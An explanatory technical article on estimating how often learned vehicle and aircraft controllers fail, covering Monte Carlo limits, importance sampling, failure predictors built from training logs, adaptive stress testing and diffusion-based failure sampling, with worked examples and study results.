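# Searching for rare failures of learned controllers in road and rail transport

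## What it means to estimate how often a learned controller fails

Testing for rare failures is the part of vehicle safety engineering that deals with accidents too infrequent to appear in ordinary trials. A controller, or policy, maps what a car, truck or train observes to its next action. Learned controllers are harder to test because this mapping is a trained neural network, with no line-by-line logic for engineers to inspect. Developers therefore judge them mainly by running them, mostly in simulators. A good controller can complete thousands of simulated runs without an accident, so various methods steer the simulation toward dangerous states to make failures appear sooner. Some methods only find failures, while others also calculate how often the controller would fail in normal operation, a step that is much easier to get wrong.

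*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) proposes measuring the probability of an accident in ordinary traffic, rather than asking whether a controller is safe in every scenario. No controller is, because other drivers can cause a crash whatever it does, and attempts to rule out the scenarios where the controller is not at fault run into endless exceptions.

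Much of the vocabulary comes from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which covers machines run by software, chiefly cars and aircraft. "Black-box" means that the tester feeds inputs to the system and watches what it does, without relying on knowledge of its internals.

### A car, a crossing and a noisy sensor

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing as someone steps off the kerb. The simulator's state consists of the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and it is updated ten times a second. At each step, a sensor model turns the state into an observation, which is the pedestrian's position plus some error. The controller receives the observation and outputs an action, such as gentle braking. The simulator then computes the next state, and the cycle repeats. The run ends after ten seconds,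 and its trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and random inputs. The failure set consists of all trajectories in which the car hits the pedestrian.

The disturbances are the random inputs, here the sensor errors and the pedestrian's changes of pace. The nominal distribution gives the probabilities that the tester assumes the disturbances and starting conditions have in normal operation. Together with the controller and the simulator, it determines the probability of every trajectory. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write the probability of a trajectory as the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each timestep, by the probabilities of the disturbance, observation, action and next state. The failure probability, p, is the total nominal probability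 of the failure set.

Testers usually build the nominal distribution from recorded data or expert judgement, but they can also base it on a safety requirement. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the driving software of a commercial truck with errors in the perceived position of a nearby vehicle. They drew the errors from a bell curve whose spread along the road is one metre plus 2 percent of the distance to that vehicle, which gives two metres at a range of fifty metres. The curve is an upper limit, meant to represent the worst sensor that the requirement would still accept rather than any measured sensor. A failure probability computed from it would therefore refer to that requirement.

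The estimate also depends on the choice of failure set. In one batch of 300 steered runs, Warner and colleagues counted nine collisions and ten more runs in which the truck came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. Including these near-misses roughly doubles the number of failures.

In the crossing example, p is the probability of a collision per approach, so a fleet that makes a million approaches a day at p = 10⁻⁶ would average one collision a day. Converting p to a rate per kilometre also requires knowing how many such crossings cars meet per kilometre, on average.

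### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

The least ambitious task is to find any failure at all, which the literature calls falsification. It produces one trajectory in which the car hits the pedestrian. An engineer can replay the trajectory and perhaps repair the cause, but all it shows about frequency is that p is not zero. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding an input that makes a language model fail does not show how often the failure occurs.

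A second task is to find the most likely failure, the trajectory in the failure set with the highest nominal probability. This sounds closer to a risk figure than it is. Suppose one failure at the crossing needs a single freak sequence of sensor errors with probability 10⁻⁹. Another can come about through 10,000 different sequences, each with probability 10⁻¹². The first contains the most likely trajectory. The second is ten times as probable in total, because 10,000 × 10⁻¹² is 10⁻⁸. (With continuous disturbances, such as errors in metres, a single trajectory has only a probability density, and the number is harder still to interpret as a risk.)

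The third task is to sample the full range of failures by drawing failure trajectories in proportion to their nominal probability. A failure mode is a group of failure trajectories that come about in the same way, and in this example about ten in eleven draws show the second mode. Corso and colleagues do not include this task among their three, but later work treats it as a separate goal, partly because searches for a single failure tend to settle on one mode. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) describes this weakness. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a generative model, of the type that produces images from noise, to output failure trajectories.

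*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) checks whether such a model has captured the full range of failures by comparing the failures it generates with a reference set from ordinary unsteered simulation. The model scored 0.80 on coverage, which is roughly the share of reference failures that have a generated failure close by. It scored 0.89 on density, against 0.64 for an older method. Density falls when a method produces many failures that are rare or absent in the reference set. The comparison is fair, but testers can collect a reference set only where unsteered simulation already produces plenty of failures.

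Even a perfect sample of failures does not determine the failure probability, because it shows only the share of failures that belongs to each mode. Two controllers could fail in exactly the same ways and in the same proportions while one fails a thousand times as often as the other. The fourth task is therefore to estimate the failure probability. Only this estimate can serve as a risk figure, and only if it is reported with its uncertainty and the nominal distribution on which it is based.

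The share of steered runs that end in failure is the figure most easily misread. Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 unsteered simulations of the truck and saw no collisions. When a reinforcement-learning search chose the sensor errors, 94.6 percent of runs ended in a collision, compared with 3.1 percent when a generative model chose them. These percentages describe the searches and are not estimates of the truck's collision rate. In tuning runs for the reinforcement-learning search, changing only the learning rate, from 0.001 to 0.0003, raised the share of failing runs from 3 to 96 percent. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) therefore scores falsification by the share of failing runs, the search for the most likely failure by the likelihood of the best one found, and the probability estimate by other measures.

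### Why plain Monte Carlo is slow

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw starting conditions and disturbances from the nominal distribution, run the simulator N times and divide the number of failures by N. This is plain Monte Carlo simulation. Count each run as 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. Such a count has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the average of N independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error:

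relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) when p is small

In N runs with failure probability p, the tester can expect to see Np failures, and the relative error of the estimate depends almost entirely on that number. A relative error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures, which takes 10⁸ runs when p = 10⁻⁶. *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling* (Biondini, 2015) gives the same number of runs.

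The cost can be estimated from the timings in Warner and colleagues. Their 2,000 unsteered runs took a little over 26 hours, or 47 seconds each. At that pace, 10⁸ runs would take one machine about 150 years. Spread over many machines at the 1.20 dollars an hour that they quote, those runs would cost about 1.6 million dollars for one scenario and one version of the software. A large company might be able to afford that, but for p = 10⁻⁹ the cost would be a thousand times higher.

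Setting an upper limit on p takes fewer runs than estimating it. If 2,000 runs pass without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 0.15 percent, or 1 in 670. (Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that Corso and colleagues give for this case, is far looser and excludes only values above about 3 percent.) Showing that p is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. So the truck's clean record could come from a very safe planner or from one that no operator would accept.

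### The importance-sampling identity

Importance sampling draws the runs from different probabilities, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change afterwards. Write n(τ) for the nominal probability of a trajectory τ, and let F(τ) be 1 if τ is a failure and 0 if it is not. By definition,

p = Σ n(τ) F(τ)

where the sum runs over all trajectories (an integral replaces it when disturbances are continuous). Now choose another distribution q(τ), the proposal distribution, and multiply and divide each term by it:

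p = Σ q(τ) · [n(τ)/q(τ)] · F(τ)

The value is unchanged, but the right-hand side is now an average over runs drawn from q. The ratio w(τ) = n(τ)/q(τ) is the importance weight. The tester draws N runs from q, adds up the weights of those that failed, and divides by N.

In the crossing example, suppose a sensor fault freezes the picture for a second in one approach in a thousand, and the car hits the pedestrian in a tenth of the runs with the fault and never without it, so that p = 0.0001. A plain simulation of 1,000 runs would contain about one frozen picture and most likely no collision. The tester instead switches the fault on in half the runs. Each run with the fault gets the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each run without it gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Of 1,000 runs, about 500 contain the fault and about 50 end in a collision. The raw failure rate is 5 percent, which is 500 times too high,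 but the weighted estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which equals p. The relative error of this estimate is about 14 percent, and plain Monte Carlo would need about 526,000 runs to match it.

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value. Its variance measures how far the estimates from those repetitions scatter around their average. Neither property determines the other, and a user who runs the experiment once has reason to care about both.

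The weighted estimate is unbiased as long as q gives positive probability to every failure that has positive nominal probability. If q never produces one of these failures, that failure is missing from the estimate, which converges to a value that is too low however many runs the tester adds.

A proposal can meet this condition and still give poor estimates. Suppose that the car also hits the pedestrian, for some unrelated reason, in one in 20,000 runs without the fault. The true p is now about 0.00015. The proposal still allows these collisions, so the estimate remains unbiased. But the tester has halved the number of runs in which they can happen, so only about one in forty sets of 1,000 runs will contain one. In the other thirty-nine sets, the estimate is near 0.0001, which is too low. In the set that does contain one, that single collision, with weight 1.998, raises the estimate to about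 0.0021, fourteen times the true value. This proposal has poor coverage, which means that it does not adequately reach every failure mode that has nominal probability. In the worst case, the estimate misses a mode altogether.

The best proposal is q(τ) = n(τ)F(τ)/p, which draws only failures, in proportion to their nominal probability. Every weight then equals p, so the estimate has no variance and a single run gives the answer. As Biondini notes, nobody can use this proposal directly, because writing it down requires the unknown p. However, it is also the target distribution in the third task, and many estimation methods are attempts to approximate it.

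The estimate is also unbiased only relative to the nominal distribution. If real sensors freeze in one approach in a hundred rather than one in a thousand, the calculation above still returns 0.0001, with no sign of the error. More sampling does not correct errors in the nominal distribution. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their accident probability is meaningful only insofar as data allow an estimate of how other drivers behave.

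### What a tester can steer

Corso and colleagues hold the system under test and its simulated environment fixed and vary only the disturbances, which can enter a run at several points.

The simplest things to vary are the starting conditions, such as the car's speed, the distance to the crossing and where the pedestrian stands. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to whole sets of starting states. Its guarantee holds for a finite number of runs and limits the error of the estimate with a stated confidence, which accounts for the chance of drawing unrepresentative runs. A search can also vary sensor errors, as in the truck study, which altered the position that the planner received for the nearest vehicle. It can vary other road users too. O'Kelly and colleagues varied the starting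 positions and speeds of the surrounding traffic, along with the parameters of a learned model of human driving.

The controller's own random actions are the least familiar case. Some controllers draw each action from a set of probabilities, and Delecki and colleagues include this randomness among the things a disturbance can control. The most developed example, from outside transport, is Yang and colleagues' method for estimating how often a language model produces a given kind of output from a fixed input. They copy the model, change the copy's internal weights until the rare output becomes common, draw samples from the copy, and weight each sample by the ratio of its probability under the original to its probability under the copy. They report that, for events rarer than one in ten million with independent reference values, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain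 Monte Carlo, even with training included. A similar approach to a driving controller would need access to the probabilities it assigns to its actions, which a strict black-box test does not provide. A controller that always gives the same action for the same observation has no such randomness to control.

In all of these cases, steering changes the test but not the deployed controller. When the tester steers only the disturbances, the controller's action probabilities and the simulator's rules of motion appear in both n(τ) and q(τ), so they cancel in the weight. Delecki and colleagues show that the weight is then the product, over all timesteps, of the disturbance's nominal probability divided by its probability under the proposal. Because these ratios multiply, a proposal that looks only slightly off at each timestep can still ruin an estimate. Over 100 timesteps, a ratio of 1.1 at each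 step gives a weight of nearly 14,000, and a ratio of 0.9 gives less than 0.00003.

A developer may retrain the controller after seeing the failures that a steered test found. The retrained controller is a new system under test with its own failure probability, so the old estimate does not apply to it.

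## Using weaker versions of a driving agent to find its failures

The failures of a controller's earlier versions can still show where it is likely to fail after retraining. The idea comes from *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), in which Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tested two agents (controllers that learn by trial and error). One drove a simulated car and the other controlled a simulated humanoid body.

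A well-trained agent succeeds in almost every run, and a record of those successes doesn't show which starting conditions came close to failure. Weaker versions of the same agent, from earlier in training, failed often. Training software can log those runs as they happen, so collecting the failures requires no extra simulation.

### From training log to failure predictor

For each training run, the log records the starting condition x, such as the car's speed or the shape of the road, and whether the run failed. It also records information about the agent at that time, such as how many runs it had completed. The tester discards the earliest runs, in which the agent acted almost at random and failed regardless of the starting condition. The tester then trains a neural network on the remaining runs to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting condition and the information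 about the agent. To get predictions for the final agent, the tester sets the information about the agent to its values at the end of training.

How much of the log to discard is a matter of trial and error. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, tried nine cut-offs between 5 and 80 percent. The best predictor came from discarding 50 percent for a parking task, 10 percent for a humanoid and 30 percent for a driving task. A low cut-off leaves in many failures unrelated to the starting condition, and a high one leaves few failures to learn from.

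The predictor covers only what is fixed before the run begins. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that the predictor does not apply when the tester chooses a new disturbance at every timestep.

### One predictor, two uses

To search for a failure, the tester draws many starting conditions from the nominal distribution, say 1,000, scores them all with the predictor, and simulates only the highest-scoring one. The tester repeats this until a run fails. This saves time only if scoring is much faster than simulation, which it usually is. In *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), scoring a starting condition takes about a millisecond per model, while one simulator run can take tens of seconds.

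This search only finds failures. To estimate their probability, the tester uses the same predictor to build a proposal distribution:

q(x) = n(x) f(x)^α / Z, where Z = Σ n(x) f(x)^α

Here n(x) is the nominal probability of the starting condition, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The importance weight of a run is n(x)/q(x) = Z/f(x)^α. The tester can estimate Z by averaging f(x)^α over a large separate sample of starting conditions, which needs no simulation.

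The exponent α controls how far the tester trusts the predictor. At α = 0 the method is plain Monte Carlo, and at α = 1 it samples in proportion to predicted failure. Even a perfect predictor should not have α = 1 if chance also plays a part during the run. Write g(x) for the true probability that the final agent fails from x. With N runs, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N) · [Σ n(x)² g(x)/q(x) − p²]

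and the proposal that minimises it is proportional to n(x)√g(x), so the ideal exponent is one half. If two starting conditions are equally common and the agent fails from them with probabilities 0.01 and 0.0001, the tester should run the riskier one ten times as often, not a hundred times. (The zero-variance proposal described earlier requires control over the whole trajectory, and here the tester controls only its start.)

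The weaker agents do not bias this estimate, as long as f(x) is above zero wherever the final agent can fail. Every run counted in the estimate uses the final agent, and the older versions only influence where those runs start.

### How many runs each method needed

Uesato and colleagues report that their method found failures and estimated failure rates orders of magnitude faster than plain Monte Carlo, in minutes to hours rather than days. They checked the estimates against plain simulations of 5 million and 20 million runs. The check is fair, but its precision is limited. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, for example, 5 million runs contain about 50 failures, so the reference value has a relative error of about 14 percent. The check is also impossible for an agent whose failures are too rare for plain simulation to find.

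In another comparison, of 50 policies, plain Monte Carlo found no failures in 36, so it could not be used to choose the safest of those 36.

Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, repeated the search on learned braking controllers. In their simpler scenario, a car detects an obstacle 100 metres ahead on a uniform road, and only its speed varies between runs. In the other, the road also has a patch whose friction, size and position vary. They counted the simulated runs needed to find a failure, averaged over 100 failures:

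| Search method | Uniform road | Road with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 10,738 | 22,252 |
| Failure predictor | 6 | 36 |
| Gaussian mixture | 3,991 | 4 |
| Predictor and mixture combined | 3 | 5 |

The Gaussian mixture, which is their addition, is a sum of bell curves fitted to the starting conditions of earlier failures. The tester draws new starting conditions from it. The combined method alternates between tests from the predictor and tests from the mixture, and it updates the mixture with the failures that the predictor finds. Testers can also add failures from other sources, such as expert knowledge or real-world records, although these experiments did not.

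The agents had trained for 5,000 and 15,000 runs. At these failure rates, testing each agent with as many plain runs as it had trained on would have about a 63 percent chance of finding no failures on the uniform road and about a 51 percent chance on the road with a patch.

The uniform road is an easy case for the predictor because only speed varies, and a fast approach is hard for weak and strong versions of the agent alike. The mixture did badly there, which Vardhan and Sztipanovits attribute to the training failures being far from the final agent's failures. If the predictor has learned that risk rises with speed, it can still assign high risk to speeds above those in the old failures, whereas bell curves fitted to the old failures rarely generate such speeds. This may explain why the predictor did better, but the experiment does not isolate this effect.

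In the study, the predictor's quality also varied a lot with the training process. Agents do not improve steadily during training, so a later version can be worse than an earlier one or fail in different ways. Smaller training updates, meant to make improvement steadier, had little effect. The study searches for failures but does not estimate their probability.

### Do weak and strong agents fail in the same places?

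Everything so far assumes that the final agent is more likely to fail from starting conditions where a weaker version failed. Xu and colleagues tested this most directly. They reran thousands of starting conditions from the training logs of a parking agent, a humanoid and a driving agent, using the final version of each. In the parking task, 71 recorded failures became passes and 20 recorded passes became failures. The figures were 439 and 406 for the humanoid, and 227 and 291 for the driving agent.

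Combining these counts with the failure rates in the full logs gives approximate percentages:

| Task | Recorded failures that fail again | Recorded passes that now fail | Final agent's failures that were recorded passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% | 57% |
| Driving | 62% | 6% | 44% |

The assumption therefore holds, but loosely. A recorded failure makes a new failure about ten times as likely for the humanoid and the driving agent, and nearly ninety times as likely in the parking task. Yet a large share of the final agent's failures start from conditions in which an earlier version passed. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since each label comes from a single run and agents often add random noise to their actions during training. A more serious limitation is that these final agents fail in 1.4 to 12.8 percent of runs, and the overlap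 may be quite different for an agent that fails once in 100,000 runs.

Biagiola and Tonella tested the assumption less directly, by using the search of Uesato and colleagues as a baseline. In 100 tests, the search found an average of 13 failures in parking, 5 in driving and 1 with the humanoid, while random testing found about 1 in each task. The humanoid result is odd because the humanoid predictor was the best of the three at predicting outcomes in the training log. Of the starting conditions it marked as failures, 62 percent were failures, compared with about 25 percent for the other two. Biagiola and Tonella blame the search rather than the predictor, because a humanoid's starting pose has 47 continuous values and a random list of candidates rarely contains a very difficult pose.

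Their own tool, Indago, therefore changes the starting condition step by step to raise the predicted risk, often beginning from a recorded failure. In its recommended setting, it found about 50 percent more failures than the baseline across the three tasks, though no more in parking. Xu and colleagues, who count only new failures, later showed that starting from recorded failures can lead a search to repeat them. In one of their driving experiments, a search of this type produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, of which 33 were exact copies of failures already in the log.

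Biagiola and Tonella also tested agents trained in easier environments, for which replaying training failures did little or no better than random testing. They replaced the yes-or-no failure label with a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as how far the car strayed from the middle of the road, so that near misses could also guide the search. Out of 100 tests, this search found 3 failures in parking, 12 with the humanoid and 10 in driving, compared with 1, 1 and 2 for replay.

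*DreamTest* learns from every step of the logged runs. Its model predicts how a run would unfold from a new starting condition and scores how likely it is to end in failure. In all three tasks, these scores ranked the final agent's failures above its passes better than Indago's classifier did. Xu and colleagues use the score only for ranking, do not attempt an estimate, and warn that the score may not be a calibrated probability. It could still serve as f(x) in a proposal, because the importance weights correct for a badly scaled predictor.

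How much old failures help also depends on how the new system relates to the old one. Corso and Kochenderfer distinguish two cases. In the first, a system improves from version to version, and its remaining failures may be a narrower set of the old ones. In the second, systems have similar ability but behave differently, so a disturbance that defeats one may be harmless to another. They also found that simply continuing from an earlier search often gave worse final results than starting from scratch.

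### When the final agent fails in a new way

Suppose 1 percent of simulated roads contain a hairpin bend. Weaker versions of a driving agent crashed mainly on these roads, so the predictor gives hairpin roads a score of 0.01 and ordinary roads a score of 0.000001. The final agent crashes on one in 1,000 hairpin roads. It also crashes on one in 100,000 ordinary roads because of a fault it developed late in training. Each type of road contributes about 0.00001 to the true failure probability, which is therefore about 0.00002.

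A search that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates will almost always test a hairpin. It needs about 1,000 runs to find a crash, compared with 50,000 for plain Monte Carlo, but it will not find the new fault. If training had eliminated the hairpin crashes, the search would keep testing hairpins and find nothing.

The estimate depends heavily on the exponent α. With α = 1, only about 1 percent of runs take place on ordinary roads. In 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing the new fault is about one in 1,000, so almost every repetition of the experiment would give an estimate of half the true failure probability. If the fault did appear, that single crash would make the estimate about 500 times the true value. With α = 1/2, half the runs take place on ordinary roads. The chance of seeing the fault rises to about one in 20, and a single such crash would make the estimate about ten times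 the true value.

Uesato and colleagues use the exponent as such a safeguard, to keep the proposal closer to the nominal distribution than the raw predictions would. They also use a pseudocount, a small constant that keeps predictions away from zero and so limits the largest weights. The tester can also run plain Monte Carlo in parallel. If half of all runs are plain, a search takes at most about twice as many runs as plain Monte Carlo alone, however bad the predictor is.

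The predictor saves runs only on failures that resemble those in the training log. The fault in the hairpin example is new, so a 95 percent chance of seeing it takes about 300,000 plain runs, or about 600,000 runs with α = 1/2.

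## Searching for likely collisions, from a pedestrian crossing to a commercial truck

A failure predictor ranks starting conditions, but many collisions depend on what happens later in the run. For example, a pedestrian may slow down just as the sensor misplaces him by a metre. A run of 100 timesteps with one sensor error at each gives the tester 100 numbers to choose. Adaptive stress testing treats this choice as a series of decisions. A second agent, the adversary, observes the simulation, picks the next disturbance and receives a reward. It learns by trial and error to make the car crash, using disturbances that are as probable as possible.

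### The reward and why it adds up to a log-probability

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the adversary one of three rewards:

- at each timestep before the end, log n(a|s), the logarithm of the nominal probability of disturbance a in state s
- at the end of a run that fails, a fixed bonus R
- at the end of a run that does not fail, −d, where d measures how far the run was from failure, such as the closest distance between car and pedestrian

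The total reward of a failing run is therefore

R + log n(a₁|s₁) + … + log n(a_T|s_T) = R + log [n(a₁|s₁) × … × n(a_T|s_T)]

because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The starting state is fixed and the disturbances settle everything else, so the product in brackets is the nominal probability of the trajectory. Three sensor errors with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, for example, earn −2.30, −1.61 and −3.00. These add up to −6.91, the logarithm of 0.001. Since R is the same for every failure, the failing run with the highest total is the most likely failure.

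This works only if R is large enough. Suppose an ordinary approach to the crossing has a log-probability of −10 and misses the pedestrian by two metres, for a total reward of −12. A crash with a log-probability of −40 has a reward of R − 40, so if R is below 28, the adversary scores higher by letting the car pass. The miss distance gives the adversary feedback before it has produced its first crash.

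When disturbances are continuous, n(a|s) is a probability density, so its value depends on the unit of measurement. Measuring a sensor error in centimetres instead of metres divides each density by 100 and lowers the summed log density by 4.6 per timestep. This doesn't change the ranking of runs of equal length, but it favours early crashes over late ones, so the choice of unit can change which failure is "most likely".

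### From aircraft to a pedestrian crossing

Lee and colleagues developed the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The adversary controlled the pilots' own manoeuvres whenever no instruction was active. A failure was a near collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

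The prototype was a compiled program that hid its internal state, so the adversary could not directly return to an earlier state. Instead, the adversary chose the seed of the simulator's random-number generator at each timestep. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led to it. Monte Carlo tree search organises the seed sequences as a tree. It spends most runs on branches that have produced high rewards, occasionally tries less-explored branches, and completes each run with random seeds.

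With 2,000 search runs per encounter, the method found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Plain Monte Carlo found none in the same computing time. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, the method found 25 near collisions. Some happened because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs and had instructed all three to climb, a fault the developers already knew about.

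The 18 percent does not measure risk. Lee and colleagues also quote a near-collision probability of 0.017 percent, about a thousand times lower, for a later version of ACAS X. That estimate comes from plain Monte Carlo simulation of about six million encounters generated by the same statistical model of US airspace.

A variant of the method compares two systems by running both from the same seeds and rewarding cases where the first fails and the second stays safe. Across 2,700 encounters, it found 28 near collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with the older system, TCAS. With the roles reversed, it found 39. Plain simulation also favours ACAS X. However, the search returned ten trajectories per encounter, and those are hardly independent. It is safer to compare the number of encounters that produced these near collisions, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. A developer could use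 this variant to look for faults that retraining has introduced.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) extended the method to road vehicles. Their car approached a pedestrian crossing, controlled by a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following other traffic at a safe distance, rather than by a learned controller. The adversary set each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network outputs the disturbances directly.

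They counted the simulated timesteps that each search needed. For tree search, they took the average of 100 searches and multiplied it by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. The first column below undoes that multiplication:

| Scenario | Tree search, one search | Tree search, as reported | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 2 m from the middle of the lane | 4.9 million | 491 million | 0.8 million |
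| Pedestrian 4 m from the middle of the lane | 18,500 | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1.61 billion | 1 million |

Koren and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1 percent of the timesteps that tree search did. Their figures support this in two of the three scenarios, but in the second it needed 43 percent. Compared with a single tree search, it needed about one-sixth and one-sixteenth as many timesteps in the first and third scenarios, and 43 times as many in the second. The tree-search counts include only timesteps up to the first collision, before the search had settled on a final answer.

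The stronger argument for the neural network is that its crashes earned a higher reward than those found by tree search in all three scenarios. The network can move the pedestrian while keeping the sensor errors at zero, but tree search cannot, because a single seed sets all the disturbances in a timestep.

Koren and colleagues replaced the log-probability in the reward with −log(1 + M), where M is the distance of a disturbance from its average, scaled by its usual spread. If disturbances follow a bell curve, the log-probability falls with M²/2, so the two measures can rank crashes in opposite order. The substitute gives one jolt of ten standard deviations a penalty of 2.4 and ten nudges of one standard deviation a total penalty of 6.9, so training should push the adversary toward the jolt. Under the bell curve, the ten nudges are more than 10¹⁹ times as probable. The crashes in this study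 are therefore likely only by the substitute measure.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid, and the same crash again

In two of the three scenarios, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian, who had turned toward the car. Only the other scenario exposed a fault in the driving model, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped onto the road. When an adversary controls people as well as sensors, the most probable collision is often one in which a person walks into the car. Once the adversary has found such a crash, it gains little by searching for another type.

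*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) changes the reward to deal with each problem separately. For unavoidable crashes, it uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules for assigning blame. The rules set a minimum safe distance based on the speeds, reaction times and braking capacities of those involved. When the distance falls below this minimum, the car must respond properly, for example by braking at a prescribed rate. The new reward counts a collision as a success only if the car broke the rules for more than a set share of the run.

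They sampled 1,000 disturbance sequences from an adversary trained with each reward. The car was blameless in most collisions under the original reward, but under the new one it broke the rules in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. This comparison is partly circular, because the reward and the evaluation use the same rules. One of their examples is more persuasive. With the original reward, a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car, while with the new one, sensor errors cause the car to keep driving as a pedestrian walks out in front of it.

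To discourage repetition, they added a bonus for crashes that differ from earlier ones. The method cuts each path into n segments, finds the centre of each segment, and averages the distances between matching centres:

D = (1/n) Σ |cᵢ − c′ᵢ|

The bonus is proportional to the average D between the new crash and the best ones found so far. Corso, Du and colleagues tried it with two cars and two pedestrians. They counted any approach within half a metre as a failure and had each search return 25 failures. With the original reward, all 25 showed a pedestrian moving toward a car that had already stopped. With the bonus, 15 still showed this, but in four the lead car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car came too close to the first.

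Both changes affect what a later risk estimate would mean. The blame rule counts only collisions in which the car was at fault, and that set depends on the assumed reaction times and braking. Corso, Du and colleagues assumed a reaction time of zero. The bonus makes a crash's reward depend on which crashes came before it, so the crash with the highest reward is no longer necessarily the most likely failure.

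### Generating failures with a diffusion model

Diffusion-based failure sampling aims for variety from the start, by learning the whole distribution of failures. A diffusion model learns from examples to which the training procedure has added more and more noise, until only noise is left. It learns to reverse this process and can then turn fresh noise into new examples. Here each example is a complete sequence of disturbances. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* gives the following procedure:

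1. Draw disturbance sequences from the nominal distribution, 10,000 in these experiments, and simulate them all.
2. Rank the runs by how close they came to failure. Set a threshold that separates the worst share, usually half, from the rest.
3. Train the diffusion model on the sequences, each labelled with its closeness to failure.
4. Generate new sequences with labels between the current threshold and failure itself, and simulate them.
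5. Rank the new runs, tighten the threshold to their worst share, and retrain on all runs collected so far that fall within the previous threshold. Repeat from step 4 until the threshold reaches failure.

At the crossing, the first threshold might be a miss of five metres, the next three metres, and so on down to contact. The labels let the model learn how disturbances change as runs get closer to failure. In a two-dimensional test problem, removing the labels increased the number of rounds from four to eight.

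In the first round, step 2 discards the safer half of a nominal sample, which leaves the relative frequencies in the other half unchanged. But in later rounds the model learns from its own output, and no importance weights correct any drift from the nominal proportions. The tester therefore has to check whether the final failures occur in the right proportions.

The study checked this against failures from plain Monte Carlo in five problems, none of which involved a learned controller. The two hardest were a simulated lunar lander with errors in its position and angle, and an F-16 autopilot that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. The lander fails about once in 1.8 million nominal runs. Collecting its reference failures took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. Each compared method had 100,000 runs for training.

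| Problem and method | Share of generated runs that fail | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, diffusion model | 67% | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Lander, adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Lander, cross-entropy method | 0% | – | – |
| F-16, diffusion model | 69% | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| F-16, adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.002 | 0.16 |
| F-16, cross-entropy method | 42% | 0.34 | 0.74 |

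The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a simple distribution, here two bell curves, to the most dangerous runs. Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail more often than the diffusion model did, but the crashes it found resembled only 3 percent of the reference failures. Coverage is a slightly unfair measure of adaptive stress testing, which aims to find one likely failure, but the low score still shows that its crashes represent little of the failure set.

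In these problems, every run began from the same state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* extended the method to varying starting states at a four-way junction. The tested car enters from the south and reacts to noisy measurements of one other vehicle. Each direction from which that vehicle can come has its own diffusion model, and reference failures come from up to 707 million plain runs:

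| Other vehicle comes from | Failure rate in plain Monte Carlo | Share of generated runs that fail | Coverage, diffusion model | Coverage, cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.3% | 0.80 | – |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.6% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The cross-entropy method produced no failures for the south. The diffusion model had better coverage everywhere, but in the west more than half of the reference failures had no generated failure nearby.

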